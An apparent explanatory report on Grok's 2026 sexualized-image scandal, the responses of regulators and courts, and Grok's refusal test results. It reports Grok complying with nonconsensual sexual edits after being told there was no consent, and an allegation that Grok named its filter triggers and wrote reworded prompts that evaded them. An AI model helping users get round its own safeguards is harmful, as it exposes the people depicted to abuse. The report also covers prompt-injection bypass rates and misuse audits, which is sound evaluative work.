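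Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that the CCDH also did not examine the original photographs or the users' requests, or establish whether anyone had consented. Some of the three million pictures may show women who were already wearing swimwear, people who asked Grok to edit their own photographs, or invented characters. Musk's picture of himself in a bikini would count too. The figure is therefore not a count of nonconsensual images. To find the share made without consent, researchers would have to match each picture with the request and the original post, and ask at least some of the people shown whether they had consented.

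The CCDH and the Times roughly agree on the number of images of women. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* reports that almost two million of the CCDH's three million images showed women, and the Times found at least 1.8 million over a period two days shorter. Much of the difference between their totals comes from images the Times did not try to count, such as those of men. The 24-hour analysis found a broadly similar rate of 160,000 images a day, somewhat below the averages of 200,000 for the Times and 273,000 for the CCDH.

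All these figures cover only what Grok posted publicly on X. Grok's separate app and website also made sexual images in private. AI Forensics analysed about two thousand conversations from there and found much more explicit material, most of it depicting nudity or sexual activity, so the public counts leave out some of the worst images. Conversations that outsiders can obtain are unlikely to be typical, so the sample is weak evidence of how often people used Grok to make such images.

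### How many images showed children

The CCDH found 101 sexualized images of likely children in its sample (0.5%) and extrapolated to an estimate of 23,338 on X. Each image in the sample represents about 231 on X, so small differences in the count have large effects on the estimate.

The standard error of a small count like this one is roughly its square root, which here is about 10. The 95 percent range extends about twice that far either way, from around 81 to 121 images. Multiplying by 231 gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. The uncertainty is about 20 percent either way, compared with 1 percent for the total of three million. The CCDH said Grok made such an image every 41 seconds, but the interval could have been anywhere from 34 to 50 seconds.

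Misjudged ages could affect the estimate more than sampling error. Neither software nor people can reliably tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old in a picture. If 20 of the 101 images classed as showing children showed young adults, the estimate would fall to about 19,000. Missed children could change it more, because the sample contained almost 12,900 other sexualized images that the CCDH did not class as showing children. If just one in 200 of those showed a child, the estimate would rise to about 38,000.

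AI Forensics found a lower share. In Bouchaud's sample, 2 percent of the images showed people who looked 18 or younger, but most of these were not sexualized. He examined them by hand and found 30 of young women or girls in minimal attire, some of them very young. That is 0.15 percent of the sample, less than a third of the CCDH's share, and a difference this large is very unlikely to be chance. Bouchaud's period ended a week earlier, his sample was not random, and he used different criteria. At his rate, the CCDH's total of 4.6 million images would include about 7,000 such images. The true number is probably in the thousands or tens of thousands, and these samples do not support a more precise estimate.

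They also do not show how many of the images were legally CSAM. Laws differ on what makes a picture of a child sexual, and Bouchaud declined to give a legal assessment.

His examples do show how some of the images came about. In most cases, teenagers, the large majority apparently girls, had posted pictures of themselves and asked Grok for something innocent, such as a portrait as a ballerina. The product let strangers edit the same pictures without the teenagers' consent, and when they replied with sexual or degrading requests, Grok complied.

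Holyrood reports that 29 of the 101 images of children were still publicly accessible in posts on 15 January. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* describes one of them, in which a user had turned a girl's "before-school selfie" into a picture of her in a bikini. Even after X removed a post, anyone who had the image's direct address could still view it.

### What the people in the pictures said

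On 5 January, a woman replied to a sexualized image of herself with "Immediately delete this." She added that she had not given her permission, according to Conger and colleagues. Because Grok had posted the picture, her reply went to the chatbot's account, and the man who had requested the picture didn't need to answer.

Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, told The Guardian she was horrified that users had made sexualized pictures of her, including one from a photograph taken when she was a child. She considered the pictures a form of revenge porn. According to Indicator, she says X took away her ability to earn money from her posts after she spoke up. She later sued xAI. She struggled to get the images stopped despite her public profile and personal connection to Musk, which suggests that ordinary users had little chance.

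Another woman tried the tool on herself because she didn't believe the reports. The Present Age's *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* identifies her as Smith and quotes what she wrote on X. She gave Grok a photograph from her First Holy Communion, a Catholic ceremony usually held in early childhood, and it complied. "It's real," she wrote. One test can't show how often Grok did this, but the girl in the photograph was clearly a child. Smith also worried about abuse within families, where relatives already have photographs of the children.

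AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) reports that the CCDH also identified public figures among those affected, including the singers Taylor Swift and Nicki Minaj, the actress Selena Gomez, the former US vice president Kamala Harris and Sweden's deputy prime minister Ebba Busch. Salvaggio feared that such images would discourage women from expressing opinions, since any hostile reader could retaliate by posting undressed images of them. No survey of women on X has measured this effect, but the fear is reasonable when the picture appears directly beneath a woman's post.

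Counts of sexualized images leave out some of the abuse because it did not fit researchers' definition of sexual. Users asked Grok to add blood and bruises to photographs of women. AI Forensics gives the example of removing a Muslim woman's hijab, which could humiliate her without showing anything a reviewer would classify as revealing.

### Laughter, "Legacy Media Lies" and blame

Musk first responded by joining in. He asked Grok for the picture of himself in a bikini, and he replied to the rocket in a bikini that it was kind of hot, according to The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk's X Admits Grok AI Created Twisted Child Images*. A news report in the AI Incident Database describes him reposting a bikini picture of himself on 1 January with crying-with-laughter emojis. The next day he wrote that he "couldn't stop laughing" at a toaster in a bikini. Although Musk was entitled to make fun of himself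 and none of these pictures harmed a real woman, he was advertising the trend as the company's owner when X users were already making such pictures of women without their consent.

Grok's account came closer to an admission. In one post it acknowledged "lapses in safeguards" and said that xAI was urgently fixing them and that CSAM is illegal. In another it described the pictures of minors as "isolated cases". In a third, which the Arizona Daily Star quotes, it expressed deep regret for the image of 28 December and estimated the two girls' ages at 12 to 16.

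Many headlines reported that Grok had apologized. The Present Age objected that a chatbot cannot apologize. As with Grok's explanations of its behaviour in May, outsiders could not tell from Grok's posts what the company knew or intended. The report in the AI Incident Database attributes the post about lapses to xAI, while the others appear to be ordinary chatbot replies to users. The ambiguity was convenient for xAI, because the public saw what looked like remorse and no executive had to answer for it.

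On 2 January, Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) reported that the images of minors appeared to violate xAI's own policy and that the company had not commented. Reporters who wrote to xAI got an automated email that read "Legacy Media Lies". AFP was still receiving it on 22 January, when it asked about the CCDH's findings. Because xAI sent the same reply whatever the question, it did not deny any particular fact or help reporters find out which safeguards had failed.

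On 3 January, Musk wrote that people who made illegal content with Grok would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". X's safety team made the same statement. The users who requested these images bear responsibility for them, and punishing the worst offenders may deter others. But the comparison with uploading omits xAI's part. Users upload pictures they already have, whereas Grok created these pictures and published them from an account that xAI ran. Salvaggio argued that the company was presenting its product as a neutral tool when its own design decisions had determined what it would make. Musk's warning also covered only illegal content, and in many places it was uncertain whether a bikini picture of an adult was illegal.

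On 6 January, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that a four-day surge had brought the highest engagement in the company's history. Conger and colleagues point out that he did not mention the images, and other news may have contributed to the surge.

Musk made his most specific defence on 14 January, after X had begun to restrict the feature. He said that he knew of "literally zero" images by Grok that showed naked minors. This did not contradict the main findings of the CCDH and AI Forensics, because neither had based its count on nudity, and the children in the images they found were mostly wearing swimwear, underwear or transparent clothes.

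However, there was evidence against Musk's denial itself. A week earlier, Wired had reported on about 800 pieces of content from Grok's website and app that AI Forensics had recovered. The researchers judged that almost 10 percent showed photorealistic, very young people in sexual activity. They could have been wrong about the ages, which can't be verified for AI-generated people. But the report was already public when Musk wrote, and he did not explain why he discounted it.

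The Washington Post's *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* quotes Musk as adding that Grok would refuse to produce anything illegal, and that "adversarial hacking" of its prompts might occasionally do something unexpected, which the company would fix at once. Users only had to ask for the images that AI Forensics collected around the New Year, so hacking does not explain them. Some people did look for ways around Grok's limits, especially after xAI tightened them.

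## The restrictions of January 2026 and the legal cases that followed

The first restriction on Grok's images came eleven days after X launched its image editor, and it left the editor itself open to everyone. xAI added further limits over the following months, several under pressure from governments. Regulators and courts considered who was responsible, and several of the largest cases were still undecided in December 2026.

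### What xAI closed and what it left open

In early January, people could edit photographs with Grok by tagging its account in a reply on X, pressing X's edit button, or using the Grok app or website. A limit on one of these four methods did not apply to the others.

On 9 January, Grok's account stopped making images in replies for people without a paid subscription and sent them a link to buy one. The Verge reported the same day that anyone could still make such images for free with the edit button, the app or the website, so AsiaOne's statement that the change prevented nonpaying users from generating or editing images is too broad.

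The change reduced one kind of harm. Grok's replies had put the edited picture directly under the woman's own post, whereas someone who made it in the app had to publish it himself. Paying customers are also easier to trace. But subscribers could still make the same requests without the consent of the woman in the photograph.

Virginia, which sued in November, alleges that the limit "simply made that generation profitable". The state claims that X's revenue from purchases in its mobile apps rose by 18 percent in one day, according to FOX 5 DC's *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes* (2026). Even if the figure is right, it does not show why people subscribed, since X was in the news worldwide that week and a subscription includes many other features.

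On 14 January, xAI announced that people on X would no longer be able to use Grok to edit real people into revealing clothes. The rule applied to the type of image, regardless of who the customer was, and it covered bikini edits, which xAI's older ban on pornographic likenesses had arguably missed. xAI also said it would block such images in countries where they are illegal. Because this block depends on the user's location, it does not protect a woman in a country that bans these images from a stranger in a country that allows them.

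Accounts conflict about Grok's standalone app and website. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, says that in January xAI also blocked people from using them to make or view images of real people in revealing clothes. Virginia alleges that people could still use them to make sexualized images of people who had not consented. Both accounts could be true if xAI installed a filter that often failed.

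By 19 March, xAI had made Grok Imagine a paid feature in the app and on the website, where subscribers kept their access. This ended the free access that xAI had left in place on 9 January, about ten weeks earlier.

By October, xAI had imposed stricter limits in Britain. It had blocked people with UK internet addresses from seeing, making or sharing pornographic images with standalone Grok, and had stopped companion characters such as Ani from having sexually explicit conversations with them. Ofcom had pressed for these limits to protect children, so they had little to do with consent, and they also blocked erotica about invented adults. But they show that xAI could switch off sexual images for a whole country and keep offering the rest of the product there.

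### Testing the new limits

CBS News tested the January restrictions within two weeks. On 26 January it reported that X and Grok still let users digitally undress people without their consent.

Reuters told Grok that the people in the photographs had not consented, and Grok still produced sexualized images of them, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*, which carries a Reuters report from October. This result is more damaging than the one from CBS. xAI had instructed Grok to assume good intent, but that instruction does not explain why Grok produced the images after the user had said there was no consent.

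In June, Wired found that Grok was still hosting sexualized deepfakes of famous women. A new filter doesn't remove pictures made before it, so xAI would have to search for old images and delete them. That same month, the company told Canadian investigators that it had begun to do so.

Virginia ran the latest test shortly before it sued on 23 November. Using a test account, state investigators found that Grok still turned ordinary photographs of real people into sexualized images without asking about consent. FOX 5 DC reports that when Grok's filters blocked a request, the chatbot explained which words had triggered them and wrote alternative prompts, which then worked.

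Grok's explanations of how it works are unreliable, so its account of the trigger words may have been a guess. The rewritten prompts are stronger evidence because the investigators could check whether they produced an image. If the investigators' account is accurate, the model helped reword requests that the filter had blocked. A model trained to be helpful may respond to a blocked request by finding the user a way around the block. However, Virginia chose which results to publish, and xAI has not yet had the chance to challenge them at trial.

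All four tests show that users could still get such pictures, but not how many people did. The large counts from January relied on images that Grok had posted publicly, and outsiders can see much less of what subscribers make in an app. A smaller public count would therefore not prove that the total had fallen, though it may have fallen a great deal since January.

### What the national blocks obtained

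On 10 January, Indonesia became the first country to block Grok, and Malaysia followed a day later. *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) reports that Malaysia's communications regulator said it would restore access only when xAI had put effective safeguards in place, "particularly to prevent content involving women and children". On 13 January the regulator also announced legal action, saying that X and xAI had received notices and had not dealt with the problem adequately. The Philippines blocked Grok on 16 January.

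None of the blocks lasted long. The Philippines lifted its block after five days, when xAI committed to removing certain tools over concerns about child safety. Malaysia restored access after 12 days, once X had announced additional safety measures, and Indonesia restored it after 22 days.

The blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia may have contributed to the rule of 14 January, which xAI announced within days of them, but other governments were also applying pressure. The British prime minister, Keir Starmer, had said that all options were on the table, and Ofcom had opened an investigation on 12 January that could end in a large fine or a ban. California's attorney general announced his own inquiry on 14 January. xAI has not said which of these mattered, but Britain and California are bigger markets for its subscriptions.

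The Philippine block began after the new rule, so it cannot have caused that change. It led to a separate commitment within a week, faster than any of the formal investigations. But the governments seem to have restored access based on what xAI announced or promised. CBS published its test three days after Malaysia restored access. Because some of xAI's limits vary by country, the test does not show what a user in Kuala Lumpur could do, but it is a reason to doubt that announcements alone met Malaysia's demand for effective safeguards.

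### The Canadian finding

Legal documents about Grok differ in weight. A lawsuit contains allegations, which the other side can dispute. A regulator's provisional view contains proposed conclusions, which the company can still answer. A finding is what an authority concludes after investigating.

On 11 June 2026, the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, Philippe Dufresne, published the results of an investigation he had opened in January under Canada's privacy law for private companies. He found that X and xAI had not obtained valid consent to use people's personal information for sexualized deepfakes, and that a reasonable person would not consider it appropriate to use that information for an image service that could produce them.

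Dufresne's reasoning on consent applies whatever the user intended. Mondaq's *Who Is Responsible When AI Is Misused* explains that a company would need express consent from the person shown, because such images involve highly sensitive information and fall far outside what people expect when they post a photograph. A fake picture of an identifiable woman still counts as her personal information. Dufresne rejected the companies' argument that users were responsible because they wrote the prompts. He concluded that whoever designs, deploys and sells the system remains accountable for what it does with personal information.

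Companies use a privacy impact assessment to work out how a product could harm people through their personal information, ideally before anyone uses it. Dufresne found that xAI, which launched Grok Imagine in July 2025, did not complete its assessment until March 2026, two months after the scandal. Even then, according to Mondaq's *What The OPC’s Grok Decision Means For Your Organization*, the document "did not accurately reflect" the risks to security, safety and privacy. Dufresne said of the safeguards xAI added later that "These measures should've been put in place at the outset", according to BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes*.

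Dufresne found that xAI released the tool without proper safeguards, but his finding does not establish why. Under Canadian law, a company can be at fault without intending harm, so he did not need to decide whether xAI had neglected the risk or accepted it.

Dufresne recommended that xAI suspend Grok Imagine, on X and in the standalone product, until it could show that its safeguards worked. xAI refused, but it agreed to send him quarterly reports and independent audits until the problem is fully resolved. It had already added protections during the investigation. Mondaq's *A Grok And A Hard Place* notes that the companies disputed his conclusions and said they had taken all reasonable steps. Dufresne considered the matter unresolved because they had not shown that those steps were effective. He has no power to fine them or order them to comply.

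BetaKit also mentions a new lawsuit by a former xAI engineer, who claims that the company fired him for raising safety concerns about Grok. This is only one side's account, but a trial could produce internal evidence that outsiders lack about what staff had warned of and how managers responded.

### Unfinished investigations in Europe

Ofcom is investigating X under the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to protect people in the UK from illegal content. On 14 October, nine months after opening the investigation, Ofcom said it would now decide whether X had complied with its duties. It had not yet issued a provisional view.

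Ofcom's investigators have looked at how X assessed the risk of illegal content, how easily users could report it, and how X handled those reports. Ofcom could therefore find X at fault for its procedures without deciding whether Grok should have been able to make the images. Ofcom also said in January that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in standalone Grok, because of gaps in how the Online Safety Act covers chatbots.

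The investigation has had one clear result, on a different subject. Ofcom found that some accounts without age verification could see adults-only pornography on X. X fixed the problem, and Ofcom dropped that part of the case.

On 8 January, the European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, and on 26 January it announced a formal investigation into X under the Digital Services Act. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that the outcome was still open on 3 December. The Journal's *EU ban on AI apps that can generate fake nude images* reports that Ireland's data protection authority has also opened an inquiry into X over the images.

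The French case is criminal. Paris prosecutors were already investigating X for alleged abuse of its algorithms and fraudulent data extraction, and they extended the inquiry to Holocaust denial by Grok and to the sexual deepfakes. On 3 February they searched X's Paris offices with Europol, the EU's police agency. They summoned Musk and X's former chief executive Linda Yaccarino to a hearing on 20 April. Musk did not come, and the prosecutors said his absence would not stop the inquiry.

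The prosecutors suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy over the deepfakes to inflate X's value, according to a March report in Le Monde that Vergnolle links to. SpaceX had bought xAI, X's owner, in February, so the company's valuation mattered at the time. Musk did share bikini pictures during the surge, but wanting attention for a product is common and very different from scheming to raise its price. The prosecutors' claim is still a suspicion, and a court would require proof of intent.

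### "Not a failure but a feature"

Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November 2026, naming SpaceX, X and xAI among the defendants. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, made the most direct claim about cause in any of these cases, writing that xAI had removed standard safeguards to push a lagging product to tens of millions of new users, and that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature". Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, similarly said that the lack of safety measures "was considered a feature, not a bug" (Barmann, 2026, *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*).

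These are allegations, and the states may not need to prove the one about motive. Both sued under consumer protection laws. Virginia argues that the companies misrepresented their safeguards, for example by promising "zero tolerance" for child exploitation and nonconsensual nudity, and by making "false, deceptive or misleading" statements about the January restrictions. A company can mislead customers about a safeguard whether it deliberately weakened it or neglected to build it. Motive could still affect the penalty, because Virginia is asking for up to $2,500 for each "willful violation".

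According to FOX 5 DC, Virginia's complaint alleges that Musk personally pressed staff in 2025 to loosen the limits on Grok Imagine while xAI trailed its rivals. It also alleges that xAI's safety team had only two or three people before the tool's launch, and that X laid off about half of the engineers working on trust and safety in November 2025, a month before the image editor appeared.

According to AsiaOne, both lawsuits draw heavily on investigations by news outlets, so they add little independent support for what those outlets had already reported. For example, Vergnolle gives the same figure of two or three people for the size of the safety team during most of 2025, but she takes it from a Washington Post article based on internal documents, so she is not a second source for it. Discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents, could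 test these claims.

Between September and December 2025, xAI sent more than 135,000 reports of suspected child exploitation to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American organization that passes such reports to the police. Virginia alleges that over 90 percent of them were initially useless to investigators because xAI had left out basic information about the user and location, and that xAI supplied this information only after the center intervened.

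Virginia also argues that most major AI developers designed their products so that users could not make sexualized images, specifically to avoid nonconsensual ones, and that xAI declined to do this. The comparison is relevant to whether the safeguards were feasible, but it does not show that xAI had to ban all sexual content, since xAI could have refused only sexual edits of photographs.

The states tried to settle first. Virginia says it notified the companies, and that their representatives then met with officials but failed to show that no violations had occurred. The companies also declined to sign an Assurance of Voluntary Compliance, a formal promise to follow the law.

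Several private and local cases are also under way. Ashley St. Clair sued xAI in New York in January, and three teenagers from Tennessee filed a class action in March over sexual images that a user made from pictures of them. Baltimore sued under consumer protection law the same month. In Britain, the Labour MP Jess Asato sued in June for misuse of private information. California, which opened its inquiry on the day of xAI's new rule, had given no update by late November, according to Barmann. Vergnolle also cites an accusation in another lawsuit, reported in September, that xAI trained its model on CSAM. That would be far more serious than a weak filter, and establishing it would require much stronger evidence than an accusation.

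### How xAI defends itself

xAI responded to the states' lawsuits with a full statement instead of the automated email that reporters had received in January. It called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent", whether real or AI-generated, and said that explicit images of real people made without their consent had no place on X or in Grok. It said that it acts against accounts and notifies the police when users try to break its safeguards, and that it tests and adjusts its protections "as abusers change tactics". xAI has also brought at least three federal lawsuits against users whom it accuses of making nonconsensual sexual images and CSAM.

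This defence has some merit. Users do bear some responsibility, and filters need constant adjustment because people share new ways around them within hours. Some officials have accepted the argument, including Ireland's communications minister, Patrick O'Donovan, who claimed in January that users rather than X were responsible for the images. The Irish Examiner, quoted by Hendrix and Jahangir, described this as a break with his colleagues in government.

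This explanation fits the later failures much better than the original ones. At the New Year, plain requests were enough, so users did not have to break any safeguard. Virginia also alleges that people openly traded prompts for getting around the later limits and that the companies were slow to respond. If true, this weakens the claim of continual adjustment. If Grok itself was writing the rewordings in November, xAI can hardly attribute them to abusers' ingenuity.

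The developer can be held responsible even when users are punished. In the finding, Dufresne considered the company's duty to protect personal information separately from the user's prompt. xAI's lawsuits against users may even help its critics, because each describes something that Grok made.

### The European ban on nudification tools

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act has banned AI systems that make CSAM or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban covers selling such systems, putting them into service and using them, so it applies to the person who makes the picture as well as the provider. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the rule on images of real people, which covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's "intimate parts", or of that person in "sexually explicit activities", without their "freely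 given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent".

According to The Journal, the ban bars providers from offering systems capable of producing such images unless they have "adequate technical safeguards" to prevent them, such as mechanisms for detecting abuse. The ban therefore allows Grok to stay in Europe and keep editing photographs if its safeguards count as adequate. A filter that the chatbot helps users avoid would be difficult to defend as adequate.

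Requiring consent addresses the harm better than xAI's rule about users' intentions did, but the ban defines the covered images narrowly. The typical request at the New Year was for a bikini, and the ban may not cover a picture of a woman in an ordinary bikini because it shows neither her intimate parts nor sexual activity. On paper, xAI's rule of 14 January is broader, because it applies to revealing clothes. Canadian legislators faced the same problem when they amended a criminal bill in the spring. They extended it to "nearly nude" images but voted down a proposal to include other sexualized or humiliating pictures, such as those showing a person covered in blood or bruises.

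The Commission has published draft guidelines on how the bans apply and is taking comments until 8 January 2027. National authorities and the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, will enforce the rules, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* says that on the first day of the bans, the Commission also asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their services. It made these requests under the older Digital Services Act.

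NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU after the ban began. Their operators had not withdrawn in advance, although the law had given them until 2 December to comply. The count comes from the first days of the ban, so it is weak evidence of how well the ban will work after a year.

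### Whether existing law was enough

Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule, because the Digital Services Act already obliges very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. She found that none of the three annual risk reports X has published mentioned Grok or assessed it as a risk. She argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, and that X should have included it either way. In one report, X accepted that CSAM was a "highly adversarial area" but still classed its spread on the platform as a "low risk item". X's discussion of children dealt mostly with whether they could use the platform, which does not protect them from strangers who edit their photographs.

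On this argument, a proper assessment would have identified the danger before the editor's launch, especially since users had been asking Grok to undress women since May 2025. The law required X to make such an assessment, but EU officials did not force it to. Vergnolle wants the Commission to rule that platforms cannot leave integrated services out of their reports. She warns that if the Commission fails in a case about CSAM, where illegality is "least in doubt", it is unlikely to succeed with disinformation or addictive design.

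The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok generated about 23,000 sexualized images of likely children, but this is not a count of illegal images. Most of the sexualized images Grok generated showed adults, and their legality varied by country.

Stricter enforcement of the Digital Services Act also could not make small websites that exist only to undress women in pictures assess their risks, because the act requires this only of very large platforms. The new ban applies to the tool itself, however few people use it. The Commission's vice-president Henna Virkkunen defended the ban by saying that removing pictures after the harm is done is "not nearly enough". That is a good argument for applying the ban to nudification sites, but a weaker one for applying it to Grok, because the older law already required X to prevent foreseeable harm. The Commission's AI Office will also share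 enforcement of the new ban, and the Commission has not reached a decision in its case against X after more than ten months.

Whether a new law would help depends on which powers a regulator lacks. Ofcom needs wider legal authority to investigate images made in the standalone app, which more vigorous enforcement of the present Act would not provide. Canada's privacy law covered Grok's conduct well enough for Dufresne to find a violation within five months, but he could not make xAI suspend the tool. He is asking Parliament for the power to issue orders and fines.

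## Whether Grok also refuses less on dangerous requests

Grok's best-known scandals involved hate speech and sexual images. Some of the evidence from 2025 and early 2026 suggests that Grok also helped more readily than its rivals with weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, as one would expect if xAI's permissiveness affected everything it built. By September 2026, however, the newest Grok had done better than its rivals in two comparisons, one on hacking and one on biology.

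### What xAI set out to refuse

In 2023, xAI promised safeguards against catastrophic misuse in the same announcement that advertised "spicy" answers. It described them much later, in a draft risk management framework from February 2025, the month it released Grok 3. xAI planned to train Grok to decline harmful requests and said it might add filters for questions about weapons of mass destruction and cyberterrorism. It left the choice of tests and acceptable failure rates to a later version.

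xAI released Grok 4 in July without a system card, a departure from industry practice according to Nolan's *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (2025). Six weeks later, xAI published the *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated 20 August, in which it admitted that previous generations of Grok had shown "a willingness to facilitate serious criminal activity". It did not say how often they had done so or whether rival models were any better. Still, the admission is direct evidence that Grok's early permissiveness extended beyond jokes and politics.

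According to the same document, xAI relied on its basic refusal policy for most serious crimes, including fraud and hacking. That policy applies only when the user shows clear intent. For biological and chemical weapons, xAI added filters that block detailed help with the critical steps, whatever reason the user gives.

xAI had good reason to make this exception. Musk's rule of thumb in 2023 was that Grok would tell a persistent user no more than a web search would. But a model that can find the mistake in a failed experiment offers something a search engine does not. On a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, Grok 4 answered 60 percent of the questions correctly, while human experts managed 22 percent. xAI called biology its area of highest concern.

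### How a narrow filter works on a permissive model

Making the model ruder does not weaken an input filter for chemical weapons, because the developer trains the two separately. Suppose a user asks Grok for an obscene limerick about his chemistry teacher. The filter lets the message through because it has nothing to do with chemical weapons, and Grok writes the limerick. If the user then asks how to make a nerve agent, the filter blocks the message before Grok can answer.

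A model that rarely refuses to write offensive text may therefore still often refuse questions about weapons. Developers also train the model itself to treat the two subjects differently, using examples of insults it should write and weapons questions it should decline. But rules about tone in the system prompt can weaken other limits set there, as probably happened when Grok gave advice on breaking into Will Stancil's home.

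xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), published in November, shows how well the filters worked in the company's tests. They missed 3 percent of direct requests for restricted biological knowledge and almost none for restricted chemical knowledge. When testers used prompt injection, which means adding text designed to take control of an AI system, the filters missed 20 percent of the biological requests and 12 percent of the chemical ones.

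The filter is not the only protection, because the model may refuse a request that the filter misses. Without filters, the more permissive of the two Grok 4.1 settings answered 7 percent of harmful requests on all subjects. If the model and the filter failed independently, and the 7 percent applied to biology, the proportion of direct biological requests that got past both would be:

0.03 × 0.07 = 0.0021, or about 1 in 500

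The real figure is probably higher because a request that misleads one may well mislead the other.

xAI did not publish how often these filters blocked harmless questions, so the figures do not show how much over-refusal they caused.

### xAI's test results

For its first three cards, xAI sent Grok several thousand requests that broke its rules, one message at a time, and had another model judge whether Grok helped. It also used AgentHarm, a public test that gives models with access to software tools plainly malicious tasks such as fraud or harassment. xAI continued the series with the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) and *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), although the last two use a different set of tests.

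| Model | Date of card | Harmful chat requests answered | Malicious tasks carried out (AgentHarm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | about 0% | 14% |
| Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | 5–7% | 4–14% |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | about 0% | 30% |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 1.1% | not reported |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 0.93% | not reported |

The apparent decline from Grok 4 to Grok 4.1 may not be real. While testing Grok 4.1, xAI discovered that its earlier results covered only the English requests, although it had translated the requests into five other languages. Grok 4's near-perfect score therefore doesn't measure how the model would have answered in Arabic or Russian.

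Grok 4.20 refused almost every harmful request in chat but carried out 30 percent of the malicious tasks on AgentHarm. xAI also ran an automated audit in which another AI system built detailed scenarios to pressure Grok into helping with misuse. In chat, Grok 4 cooperated in 19 percent of these scenarios, Grok 4.1 in 33 percent and Grok 4.20 in 14 percent. A model that refuses nearly every blunt request can therefore still help with the same kind of harm in a longer, more realistic scenario.

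The audit also found a weakness related to the July 2025 scandal. When the system prompt encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 cooperated 32 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for Grok 4. xAI called this a side effect of training Grok 4.20 to follow system prompts more closely. xAI had relied on the same tendency in the Grok 4 card, where it reported that Grok refused far more harmful requests when its system prompt included the refusal policy. Whether this tendency makes a model safer or more dangerous depends on how careful and well-intentioned the operator is.

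All of these scores are for text. In November 2025, xAI listed a filter for CSAM requests among Grok 4.1's safeguards, and about six weeks later Grok was editing photographs of girls into sexualized pictures. Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 later complied with none of the child safety requests in xAI's tests, but neither model produces images, so these results do not show whether xAI had fixed its image tools.

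### Hacking

The AgentHarm and chat results do not show whether Grok was laxer than its competitors, because xAI did not test them alongside it. In 2026, xAI did test competitors alongside Grok on hacking, using its own test, HackerBench. The test mixes legitimate security work with requests a model should refuse, including some "dual-use" requests that could help either a defender or an attacker.

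In the xAI results, Grok 4.6 complied with 6.9 percent of the requests it should have refused. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 complied with 22.8 percent, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with 25.0 percent, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 35.7 percent. Grok also completed all of the harmless tasks, so its low rate did not come from refusing everything. If these figures are right, its rivals complied about three to five times as often as Grok did, on a subject where a permissive developer might be expected to be lax.

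But xAI wrote the test and decided which dual-use requests a model ought to refuse. A rival model designed to give security researchers more help would score badly even if it worked as intended. xAI also left Anthropic's newer Opus 5 out of this comparison, though it included Opus 5 in its coding comparisons. And xAI evidently had trouble scoring its own test, since it corrected its HackerBench results five days after publishing the card.

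How strict a rival appears also depends on the test. In July, xAI reported that Opus 4.8 and other Anthropic models had refused every task on CyberGym, a public test of whether a model can reproduce known software flaws. But Opus 4.8 looked fairly permissive on HackerBench. The CyberGym results don't show which company is stricter, because xAI switched off Grok's safeguards for that test to measure its skill.

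### An outside test in biology

LatchBio, a company that makes software for biologists, has tested whether Grok 4.6 helps with harmful requests and whether it refuses harmless ones. Its benchmark combines routine research tasks with tasks that look routine but conceal something dangerous. A model has to identify the purpose of each task, because one that refuses based on alarming words will tend to refuse the wrong tasks.

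xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026), published on the same day as LatchBio's analysis, gives the main figures. Grok refused 59.2 percent of the dangerous tasks and completed 64.8 percent of the routine ones, and no other model scored above 50 percent on both. LatchBio combined the two scores in a harmonic mean, a type of average that stays low if either number is low:

2 × 59.2 × 64.8 ÷ (59.2 + 64.8) = 61.9

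This is close to the 62.1 percent that xAI reports as Grok's average across several software set-ups. A model that refused everything would score 100 on the dangerous tasks and zero on the routine ones, for a harmonic mean of zero.

This is the best evidence that a permissive developer can build a model that is careful about weapons, because an outside company ran the test and measured both kinds of error. Still, Grok failed to refuse about two fifths of the dangerous tasks. Grok 4.6 had refused 100 percent of dangerous biological requests in xAI's own tests, probably because LatchBio disguised its tasks more thoroughly than xAI did.

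With only 46 dangerous tasks, Grok's refusal rate has a 95 percent margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way if the tasks are treated as a random sample. xAI also wrote that Grok refused dangerous requests more reliably than any other model, but LatchBio claimed only that Grok had the best combined score. A rival could refuse more of the dangerous tasks and still score lower overall by refusing routine ones too.

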